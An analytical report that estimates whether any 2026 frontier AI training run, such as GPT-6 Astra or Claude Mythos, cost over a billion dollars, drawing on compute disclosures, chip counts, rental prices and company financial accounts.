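OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may well have cost more than a billion dollars to train, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos possibly did too, but outsiders know too little about either run to be confident. The newest hard evidence points to lower costs at Anthropic than many outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026 the company said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That much compute costs $139 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation.

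### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the statement and also said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家 reports that some of the models were far below 10^26, and that those below that threshold included models that had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning (RL).

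McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure would hurt Anthropic's competitive position somewhat. He argued that a law covering only models above 10^26 FLOP would miss some very capable ones. Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the rules, so the argument is unlikely to be an attempt to escape regulation. The figure does make Anthropic's engineers look good, though, since McCandlish also believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

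The $139 million figure could be too low for a model that received a lot of RL, which uses chips inefficiently. If half of the 10^26 operations were RL at 10 per cent utilisation, the cost would be about $350 million. It would reach a billion dollars only if almost nine-tenths of the operations were RL at 5 per cent utilisation. So the disclosure nearly rules out a billion-dollar run for most of the year's Claude models.

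In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger (reported in Willison 2025). From the cost, Epoch AI estimated that the model used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. If Anthropic had then matched the industry trend of fivefold growth a year, its models would have reached nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP by November 2026, but most of them used less than a fifth of that.

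Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of his post, reports that he also predicts a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

The disclosure also shows that a careful outsider's estimate can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN. The chip-hours and costs below assume 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

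| | Earlier guess | Guess after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Arithmetic | FP8 | 16-bit |
| H100-hours | 104 million | 51 million |
| Cost | $208 million | $101 million |

Nesov cut his estimate of the operations by a factor of four, but the implied cost only halved because he also switched to a slower number format.

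The "most" in McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above 10^26. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the company has not said how much compute they took.

### Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts show a pretraining loss of 0.250 for both, which suggests that they share a base model. If so, Anthropic paid for the pretraining once. The loss does not directly measure cost. Opus 5.5 later reached a loss of 0.243 with a smaller base model than Fable's.

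One of the two guesses in circulation about Mythos's compute comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated in spring 2026 that the model took around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's abilities, quotes his reasoning, which started from Anthropic's overall supply of computing. The analysis notes that 10^27 is roughly what the long-run industry trend would predict, but it found no reliable compute estimates for recent models to check this against.

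A typical supply-based calculation from that spring started with the one to two gigawatts of computing that each leading AI company had at the end of 2025. It assumed that Anthropic used 300 megawatts for pretraining, enough for about 200,000 H100s, for three months. That is 437 million H100-hours, or $874 million at $2 an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform 6 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers or 1.3 × 10^27 with FP8, at the same cost. The weak step is the 300 megawatts, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its chips it used for Mythos.

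In a December comment, Nesov supposes a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic for Fable 5, as part of an argument about how much compute a dangerous model needs. The next table shows the estimated cost under both guesses.

| Hardware and arithmetic | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $417 million | **$1,389 million** |
| H100, FP8 | $208 million | $694 million |
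| GB200, 16-bit | $237 million | $789 million |
| GB200, FP8 | $118 million | $395 million |

Only one of the eight results is above a billion dollars. Even if Greenblatt's figure is right, the run cost that much only if it used older chips and 16-bit numbers.

Anthropic may have used neither of these chips. It more likely used Trainium 2 chips, which Amazon has installed in large numbers for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. A Trainium 2 has about 65 per cent of an H100's 16-bit speed, so 10^27 FLOP would take 1.07 billion chip-hours. The run would cost less than a billion dollars if Anthropic paid less than $0.94 per chip-hour. Per operation, that price is 28 per cent lower than an H100 at $2 an hour, a plausible discount for a chip that Amazon designs itself. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would reach a billion dollars at $3.12 per chip-hour, which is more than the usual rent for the faster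 H100.

Nesov's figure seems to cover only pretraining, so RL could raise the total. If Anthropic added 10^26 FLOP of RL, a third as many operations as in pretraining, at 10 per cent utilisation, that stage would cost $556 million on H100s and more than double the total to $972 million.

The model's price is another check on its training compute, though a poor one. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice the price of Opus 4.6. The cost of processing input rises roughly in line with the number of active parameters, so Mythos 5 might have up to twice as many. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion, which would make the training compute up to four times as high, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP using Nesov's revised figure for Opus. That is the same as his figure for Fable 5. But Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, five times as much as Opus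 4.6, and the same reasoning would give it 25 times the compute, or 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If the two Mythos models share a base, at least one of these estimates is badly wrong. Anthropic probably set the preview price high because it had too few suitable chips to serve many customers.

A fair range for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 is $240 million to $1.4 billion. The lower half is more likely because Nesov, whose guess was lower, could take Anthropic's disclosure into account and Greenblatt could not. McCandlish's remark that people overestimate the compute behind Claude is also weak evidence against the higher guess.

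Fable 5.2, a later version, could have cost more. Its loss is 0.237, clearly better than Fable 5's. Nesov guesses that Anthropic continued to train the older base model instead of starting again. In that case, the cost of Fable 5.2 includes Fable 5's pretraining as well as its own. The total compute would have to grow 2.4 times from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to cost a billion dollars on H100s.

Training a new model as capable as Fable 5 would cost much less than training Fable 5 did. Nesov attributes about a threefold gain in efficiency to methods that became available in 2026, after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5. A developer using these methods would need about 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $139 million at the base prices.

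### The rumour of a $15 billion Mythos

Some websites give a far higher cost for Mythos. PixelMind AI, for example, puts the cost of training "Mythos 5" at $5 billion to $15 billion and describes it as having 10 trillion parameters, of which 800 billion to 1.2 trillion are active at a time.

The parameter count dates back to March 2026, before Anthropic had announced the model. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traces it to an article on the gadget site Geeky Gadgets and finds no Anthropic announcement, press release or technical paper to support it. The range for active parameters matches a guess that a forum commenter made that spring by assuming 10^27 FLOP of training. PixelMind AI gives no source or calculation for the dollar range.

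A cost of $5 billion to $15 billion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. At $2 an hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion H100-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A model with 1.2 trillion active parameters would have to process 500 trillion tokens to use that much, more than ten times as many as Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on. At $15 billion, it would have to process 1,500 trillion. Anthropic's budget was also too small. If its compute spending has grown fourfold a year, as You estimates, the company spent only about $2.5 billion on all its computing from July to September 2025, not long before it finished Mythos.

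Total parameter count is a poor guide to training cost, although the rumour may have started from the belief that a 10-trillion-parameter model must be enormously expensive. If one in eight of those parameters is active and the model trains on 120 tokens per active parameter, training takes 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and costs $1.6 billion on H100s. If only one in 30 is active, a developer might use 240 tokens per active parameter, and training would take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $222 million.

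### Spud, or GPT-5.5

Spud was the pre-release name of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Before OpenAI released it on 23 April, people who followed the industry expected it to rival Mythos, and some of them estimated that each model took about 10^27 FLOP to train.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its hardware than Anthropic has. OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's GB200 systems at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. If the run used 10^27 FLOP, it would have cost $789 million on those chips with 16-bit arithmetic, or $395 million with FP8.

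"Trained" could mean pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL), or both. SemiAnalysis reportedly said that the work at Abilene was RL. If so, OpenAI may have pretrained the model elsewhere, on older chips. If all 10^27 operations were 16-bit pretraining on H100s, they would have cost $1.39 billion.

The case for 10^27 FLOP became weaker after the release. OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 close to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and far below Mythos Preview, so it is probably smaller than people had expected. Nesov now places Opus 4.7 under 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-5.5 took only 10^26, it cost about $80 million on GB200s. Some later guesses were still as high as 1.3 × 10^27, which would cost slightly over a billion dollars. That range is too wide to be of much use, but GPT-5.5 is a weaker candidate than the model that followed it.

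### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, describes it as the largest training run in OpenAI's history, with pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. The item credits this information to another Chinese outlet, 量子位, and does not include the length of the run or the number of operations.

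The word "largest" sets only a low minimum. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5, 185 million H100-hours, implies 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at normal efficiency. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s could match that in 31 days for about $210 million.

Estimating the cost of a longer run requires an hourly rent for the GB200. It has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100 and, on Epoch AI's figures, 1.76 times the performance per dollar. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a GB200 should rent for about $2.84. The last column of the table uses $4.95 an hour, the market rent that Nvidia's similar B200 reached in April 2026.

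| Days on 100,000 GB200s | 16-bit operations at 40% utilisation | Cost at $2.84 | Cost at $4.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 × 10^26 | $409 million | $713 million |
| 90 | 8 × 10^26 | $613 million | **$1,069 million** |
| 120 | 1.0 × 10^27 | $818 million | **$1,426 million** |
| 150 | 1.3 × 10^27 | **$1,022 million** | **$1,782 million** |

The lower rent is the better guide, since OpenAI would have arranged for a site of this size long before rents rose in 2026.

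These figures cover pretraining on exactly 100,000 chips. OpenAI used more than that, and the model then went through RL. After 90 days of pretraining at the lower rent, RL would need 63 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining to bring the total to a billion dollars. That much RL would have been extraordinary in 2024 but not by 2026, considering that xAI said it had run RL "at pretraining scale" a year earlier. With 120,000 chips, pretraining alone would cost $736 million, and RL would need only 36 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining.

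The run may have cost less, because OpenAI may have finished the pretraining in two months, and it needed chips for other work. Only 133 days passed between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI began the pretraining after the first release and kept 100,000 chips on the model until the second, the whole run would have cost about $906 million. Companies often start on a new model before they release the last one, which would raise that estimate, but testing would have taken up part of the time, which would lower it.

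GPT-6 Astra seems about as likely as not to have cost a billion dollars at rental prices. This judgement is based on one reported chip count and a guess about how long training took. Knowing the total GPU-hours, which OpenAI could provide, would remove most of the uncertainty.

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had taken less. OpenAI's description of the GPT-6 run supports this prediction.

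GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, may have cost more than GPT-6 Astra. Nesov suspects that OpenAI reuses base models by pretraining them further. If GPT-6.2 Astra was made this way from GPT-6 Astra's base, its total cost includes everything spent on the first version.

We can't tell from OpenAI's published loss curve how much training the company added. On OpenAI's own test data, the loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model in November. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the research group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Much larger pretraining runs would produce a drop like that, but so would better data and algorithms. Anthropic's loss also fell quickly in 2026, while most of its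 released models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

### Gemini, Grok 5 and Meta's newest models

Google's models are the hardest to price. Epoch AI has no compute figure even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and says only that Google's resources and the model's ability imply more than 10^25 FLOP. Test scores don't help estimate training compute, because reasoning models can raise them by using more computation for each answer. The same problem affects Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

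A billion dollars also buys more computing at Google. Epoch AI puts the TPU v6e's performance per dollar at 5.88 times the H100's, so a training run would cost Google a billion dollars at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If Gemini 4 took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a number chosen only for illustration, it would have cost Google about $470 million, while an outsider who priced the same operations on rented H100s would get $2.8 billion. Google could therefore have carried out the largest training run of the year for less than a billion dollars.

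Elon Musk said in spring 2026 that xAI was training two models, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, at Colossus 2, its newer, very large data centre in Memphis. Either could be the base for Grok 5. If one parameter in eight is active and each active parameter gets 120 training tokens, the smaller model would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the larger one 1.1 × 10^27. On GB200s with 16-bit arithmetic, pretraining would cost $320 million for the smaller model and $888 million for the larger one.

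xAI's habit of using a lot of RL matters here. With as many chip-hours of RL as of pretraining, the totals double to $640 million and $1.8 billion. FP8 would halve them again, and a smaller share of active parameters could cut them much further. These are guesses on top of guesses, but they make the 10-trillion-parameter model a serious candidate if xAI has finished it.

The company has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, a billion dollars buys 500 million H100-hours, which the whole site can deliver in 14 days. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, would take 30 days. In 2024, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have taken seven months. Several companies now have enough chips for a billion-dollar run, which makes it more plausible that one has happened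 but isn't evidence that any particular model used that much computing power.

There is even less data on Meta's newest models, and Epoch AI's cost table has no Meta model after Llama 3.1 405B. To cost a billion dollars, a training run on H100s would need about 14 times the compute Meta planned for Llama 4 Behemoth. On newer chips using 16-bit arithmetic, it would need about 24 times as much. Meta may well have increased its compute that much since 2025, but any cost figure for its latest models would be invented.

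### The highest cost in Epoch AI's database

At the start of December 2026, Epoch AI's cost table listed no models from 2026. The most expensive model in the table was still Grok 4, at $500 million and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table omits too many models to show that spending on single runs stopped growing in mid-2025. It contains no Claude model, no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is listed at $8 million. The second most expensive entry is Llama 3.1 405B at $50 million, a tenth of Grok 4's cost. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both missing from the table, fall between those two and probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

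Epoch AI adds a model to the table when it has enough information to estimate the cost, and the highest-spending companies now publish the least information. Grok 4 is there because xAI talked about its cluster. The table also uses amortised costs in 2023 dollars, so a run that cost exactly a billion dollars at 2026 prices would appear slightly below a billion, even if Epoch AI had perfect information.

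### The run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic wanted to spend the time on alignment research and protecting its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy a model. Pretraining should now begin in January 2027.

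Nesov expects this to be the first Claude model larger than Fable, trained with "probably" 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Before Anthropic's disclosure, he expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8. The table shows what each guess implies, again assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chip | Earlier guess, 6 × 10^27 in FP8 | Revised guess, 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
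| GB200 | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion |

With the revised guess, pretraining costs more than a billion dollars unless Anthropic's chips perform over twice as many operations per dollar as an H100 at $2 an hour. Nvidia's newest chips and Google's TPUs might reach that. RL would add to this cost.

Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November, is probably not an early version of the model from this run. It has a loss of 0.225 and scores 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Nesov suspects it is a new model of about Fable's size, trained with the more efficient methods of 2026. If he is right, Anthropic made its best model of the year without its largest training run, and the run most likely to take the company past a billion dollars had not started by early December.

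## What do company accounts reveal about the cost of one model?

Company accounts rule out a billion-dollar run only for small developers and for the large ones' early years. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were spending so much on computing that such a run would fit easily into either budget, but outsiders cannot tell from the spending totals whether one took place. At least one model has very probably cost more than a billion dollars to develop, counting experiments, failed attempts, data and staff as well as the training run itself.

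### From a budget to one run

A company can't have spent more on a run than it spent on all its computing while the run lasted. You puts Anthropic's compute bill for the whole of 2023 at $433 million, so no Claude model trained that year can have cost a billion. That reasoning is safe, but for a larger company the cap is too high to be of much use, because most of the money goes on other things. Two further shares narrow it:

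Cost of the largest run = B × f × s

B is the company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute, f is the share of B that goes to final training runs, and s is the largest run's share of final-run spending.

The result is only as accurate as the values used for f and s, which companies rarely disclose. It also covers a single accounting period, so if a model's pretraining falls in one year and its reinforcement learning (RL) in the next, neither year's accounts contain the whole run. Finally, the accounts record what the company paid, which can be well above or below the market rent.

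### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case at a large company. It owned very little hardware that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the computing it used. Epoch AI took the bills from reports in The Information and The New York Times, which drew on documents investors received in September 2024. The reports showed $1.8 billion for serving users, $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was spread over several years, and Epoch AI counts it as $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI combines them as $5 billion of R&D.

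Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The window is shifted later to allow for the delay between training and release. Denain and Wu put the total at about $500 million, which gives the following split.

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
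| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the half-billion dollars. The costs for the other models are calculated from Epoch AI's FLOP ranges, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

| Model | Training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 million to $69 million |
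| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $1 million to $14 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $1 million to $139 million |
| The o-series | 1% to 30% of its base models' compute | up to $25 million |
| Others, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | up to $69 million |

If every model is at the middle of its range, the five rows total about $55 million. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 was $392 million, about seven times as much.

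Final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute, and one model took roughly four-fifths of that. The 10 per cent could be as low as 5 or as high as 16, given the likely cost range for GPT-4.5 ($205 million to $750 million). It also depends on the two-year schedule that Epoch AI assumed for the research compute. With a three-year schedule, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share 8 per cent.

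The spending totals seem sound, although the investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. OpenAI's audited accounts have since leaked to the blogger Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times independently verified them. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts total R&D for 2024 at $7.81 billion, enough to cover $5 billion of compute and nearly $3 billion for staff, data and everything else.

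A billion-dollar run would have taken 20 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The company had the money but spent nearly all of it on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's method can't detect a very expensive run that led to no release, because its cost would be counted in the $4.5 billion attributed to that other work.

### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compares the two companies with Anthropic, whose 2025 figures come from reporting by The Information.

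| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Serving customers | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and everything else | $2,900 million | $134 million | $120 million |
| **Total expenses** | **$9,700 million** | **$314 million** | **$312 million** |

Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai has spent a billion dollars on a single training run. At these rates, MiniMax would need more than five years to spend that much on all its R&D compute, and Z.ai nearly three. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute spending in these months as Denain and Wu found (23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai), they cost about $33 million and $22 million.

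The two companies are more useful as evidence about f. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, perhaps because a smaller company can copy methods that larger ones paid to discover. If so, MiniMax's 23 per cent is a high estimate of f for a company at the frontier.

Anthropic could have paid for a billion-dollar run in 2025, but the run would have taken 24 per cent of its R&D compute. That is a larger share than all final runs combined took at any of the three companies Denain and Wu compared.

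The $4.1 billion is less certain than the Chinese figures. It comes from a report near the end of the year, alongside company projections that the report called "optimistic". Epoch AI also assumes that "training" in that report means all R&D compute. It calculated the $2.7 billion for serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

Other evidence supports the combined total of $6.8 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's $16 billion bill, or at least $6.4 billion.

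### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's R&D expense more than doubled in 2025, to $19.18 billion. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes it was most likely for training models. The rest would include staff pay and any research computing that OpenAI bought elsewhere.

OpenAI also paid Microsoft $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue", probably mostly to serve users. The two payments total $16.6 billion, close to the $16 billion the press had reported for cloud computing.

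The number of chips supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. At $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, that year of computing was worth $15.7 billion.

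A billion-dollar run would have used about 9 per cent of the $10.59 billion, compared with 20 per cent of R&D compute spending a year earlier. But OpenAI's main release of the year, GPT-5, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the larger budget is not evidence of a larger final run.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company gives American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the filing's figure for the first half of 2026. The expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, so a billion-dollar run in those six months would have accounted for 43 per cent of that expense, which includes computing for customers.

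*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's compute spending at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion of the first-half total for the first quarter. The third-quarter figure, published in November, was $9.9 billion. A brief item on a Chinese business site, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026), puts that at 58% of revenue.

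| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | 71% |
| Second | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The nine months come to $18.8 billion, nearly three times the estimate for all of 2025.

These totals combine research with serving customers, so B has to be a guess. R&D took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, but that share may have changed a lot since. Serving customers cost about 60 per cent of revenue in 2025. At that rate, it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the company's entire compute bill. Anthropic must therefore have been earning much more from each dollar of computing, so the 2025 split is not a reliable guide to 2026.

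Anthropic has started to publish information about how it allocates its compute. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, includes compute allocation as one of three measures of AI progress, along with how much AI research AI itself carries out and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's argument that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

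A breakdown of compute by purpose can replace the guess about B, but an outsider would also need a breakdown by model and by stage of training to replace the guesses about f and s. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, and they might be able to check such a breakdown.

The prospectus also contains much larger numbers that are unrelated to the cost of training a model. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 consists mostly of a $72.4 billion accounting charge, which arose because shares it had promised to investors had become more valuable. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments for future computing and infrastructure, under contracts that last up to twenty years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The difference roughly equals Anthropic's contracts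 with SpaceX plus the leases for its planned data centres.

Mowshowitz also notes that the company had $131 billion on hand. Money alone would not have stopped it from carrying out a billion-dollar run.

### Chips from SpaceX

About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense was for short-term contracts, at much higher prices than its multi-year agreements. A training run using this short-term compute could cost a billion dollars in cash without being especially large.

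Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, each H100-hour would cost $5.71. The true price is lower by an unknown amount because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2.

At $5.71 per H100-hour, a billion dollars buys 175 million H100-hours, compared with 500 million at $2. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would have cost $1.4 billion at the higher price. Anthropic signed the first of these contracts in May 2026, after Mythos Preview came out, so the higher price could affect only later models such as Fable 5.2.

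xAI's own training is harder to follow through accounts. It trains mostly on chips that it owns, so it has no cloud bill for the run, and the cost appears mainly as electricity and depreciation, which varies with the write-off period.

Chip numbers give a more useful upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had the computing power of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, using all of it for about a month would have cost a billion dollars. Spreading that use over a longer period would have been feasible, but it would have taken a large amount of computing power away from serving customers and developing a new model.

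### A range for the largest run

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. With that figure and Anthropic's spending to September, the formula gives a range for each company's largest run. These are the assumptions:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spending on R&D, 2026 only | 40% | 50% | 60% |
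| Share of R&D compute on final runs (f) | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| Largest run's share of final runs (s) | 25% | 50% | 80% |

The first row starts from Anthropic's 60 per cent in 2025 and allows for faster growth in the number of customers. In the second row, 5 and 10 per cent are the low and central values for OpenAI in 2024, and 23 per cent is MiniMax's share. The 80 per cent in the last row is GPT-4.5's approximate share in 2024. The lower values in that row are guesses based on both companies now releasing several large models a year.

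Results above a billion dollars are in bold.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $50 million | $210 million | $750 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $130 million | $530 million | **$1,900 million** |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $7.5 billion to $11.3 billion | $90 million | $470 million | **$2,100 million** |
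| OpenAI, 2026 | $20 billion to $30 billion | $250 million | **$1,250 million** | **$5,500 million** |

The low and high columns are extremes, because each would be correct only if every assumption erred in the same direction. Based on these figures, a billion-dollar run in 2025 is unlikely at Anthropic but possible at OpenAI.

Anthropic's range for 2026 covers the whole earlier estimate for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 ($240 million to $1.4 billion), so it can't narrow that estimate. The range is consistent with the company's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Six models at the full $139 million each would cost $834 million, or 9 per cent of the middle figure for R&D compute. This leaves Mythos as the main uncertainty.

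OpenAI's middle figure for 2026 is above a billion, but it is probably too high for GPT-6 Astra. The $50 billion was a plan for the whole year, and the model came out on 3 September. In You's analysis, OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold a year. At that rate, only about $18 billion would fall in the first six months, with perhaps $9 billion of it for R&D. A billion-dollar run in that period would take 11 per cent of the R&D compute, slightly more than the share that all of OpenAI's final runs took in 2024. That isn't implausible for what OpenAI called its largest run, since a company may concentrate its chips on one model for a few months. The accounts therefore give little reason to change the estimate based on chips and days, which put the odds of a billion-dollar run at about even.

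### Has any model cost a billion dollars to develop?

It is easier to argue that developing a single model has cost a billion dollars. OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025 was $19.18 billion, which would have to be split fairly evenly among at least 20 models for each to cost less than a billion.

Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier, applied to GPT-4.5, gives about $860 million for all the computing behind the project. The audited accounts show that OpenAI also spent $2.8 billion on staff, data and other R&D costs in 2024. If only 5 per cent of that, or $140 million, went to GPT-4.5, the model cost about $1 billion to develop. The share was probably higher, because GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model and had taken several attempts.

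GPT-6 Astra is the strongest candidate for a model whose computing cost a billion dollars. If the whole project's computing cost 2.2 times as much as the final run, which is the median multiplier, the final run would have to cost only $455 million for the total to reach a billion. Pretraining on 100,000 GB200s for just 60 days would cost $409 million before any reinforcement learning, and OpenAI reportedly used more chips than that. With the smallest multiplier, 1.2, the final run would have to cost $833 million, which is still within the range of reasonable estimates. These figures exclude staff and data.

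The main objection is that much of a lab's research can't be assigned to one model. For example, OpenAI's work on reasoning methods first appeared in o1 and later helped with o3 and GPT-5. The cost of that work is harder to divide than the cost of the pretraining that Grok 3 and Grok 4 shared, because nobody knows how many later models will use it. If all of them share the cost equally, the development cost of o1 falls each time OpenAI uses the methods in another model, even years after the work was finished.

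GPT-4.5's estimated cost depends heavily on the method used. The model took roughly four-fifths of the compute for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, so dividing all R&D spending in that proportion assigns it about $6 billion. Using the smallest multiplier instead puts its computing cost at $470 million.

A narrower measure is what the company would have saved if it had never started on the model. That includes the final run, failed attempts at the same model and trial runs that were useful for nothing else. It excludes general research and staff who would have worked on another project. GPT-4.5 might have cost less than a billion dollars by this measure, particularly if the earlier attempts at Orion were small. The multipliers, which come mainly from much older models, are also weak evidence here.

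The objection is a good argument against any precise figure, and it rules out the $6 billion as a sensible answer. It is weaker against the claim that some model has cost more than a billion dollars. By 2026, the final run alone may have cost OpenAI most of a billion dollars, and a run that size also needs expensive trial runs. If the reported chip count is right, GPT-6 Astra very probably cost more than a billion dollars by any reasonable way of counting. GPT-4.5 more likely than not did too, if its failed attempts and a fair share of staff costs are included.

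### Why the accounts can't settle it

Accountants record research as an expense in the period when it takes place. Companies don't have to total those expenses for each model, and investors mostly want to know whether the whole business can make money.

The published totals also mix different costs. OpenAI's R&D line includes staff pay as well as computing for all its models. Anthropic's compute line leaves out pay but includes the cost of serving customers. To estimate the cost of one run, an outsider has to subtract staff pay from OpenAI's total or the cost of serving customers from Anthropic's, then guess how much of the remainder went to a single model.

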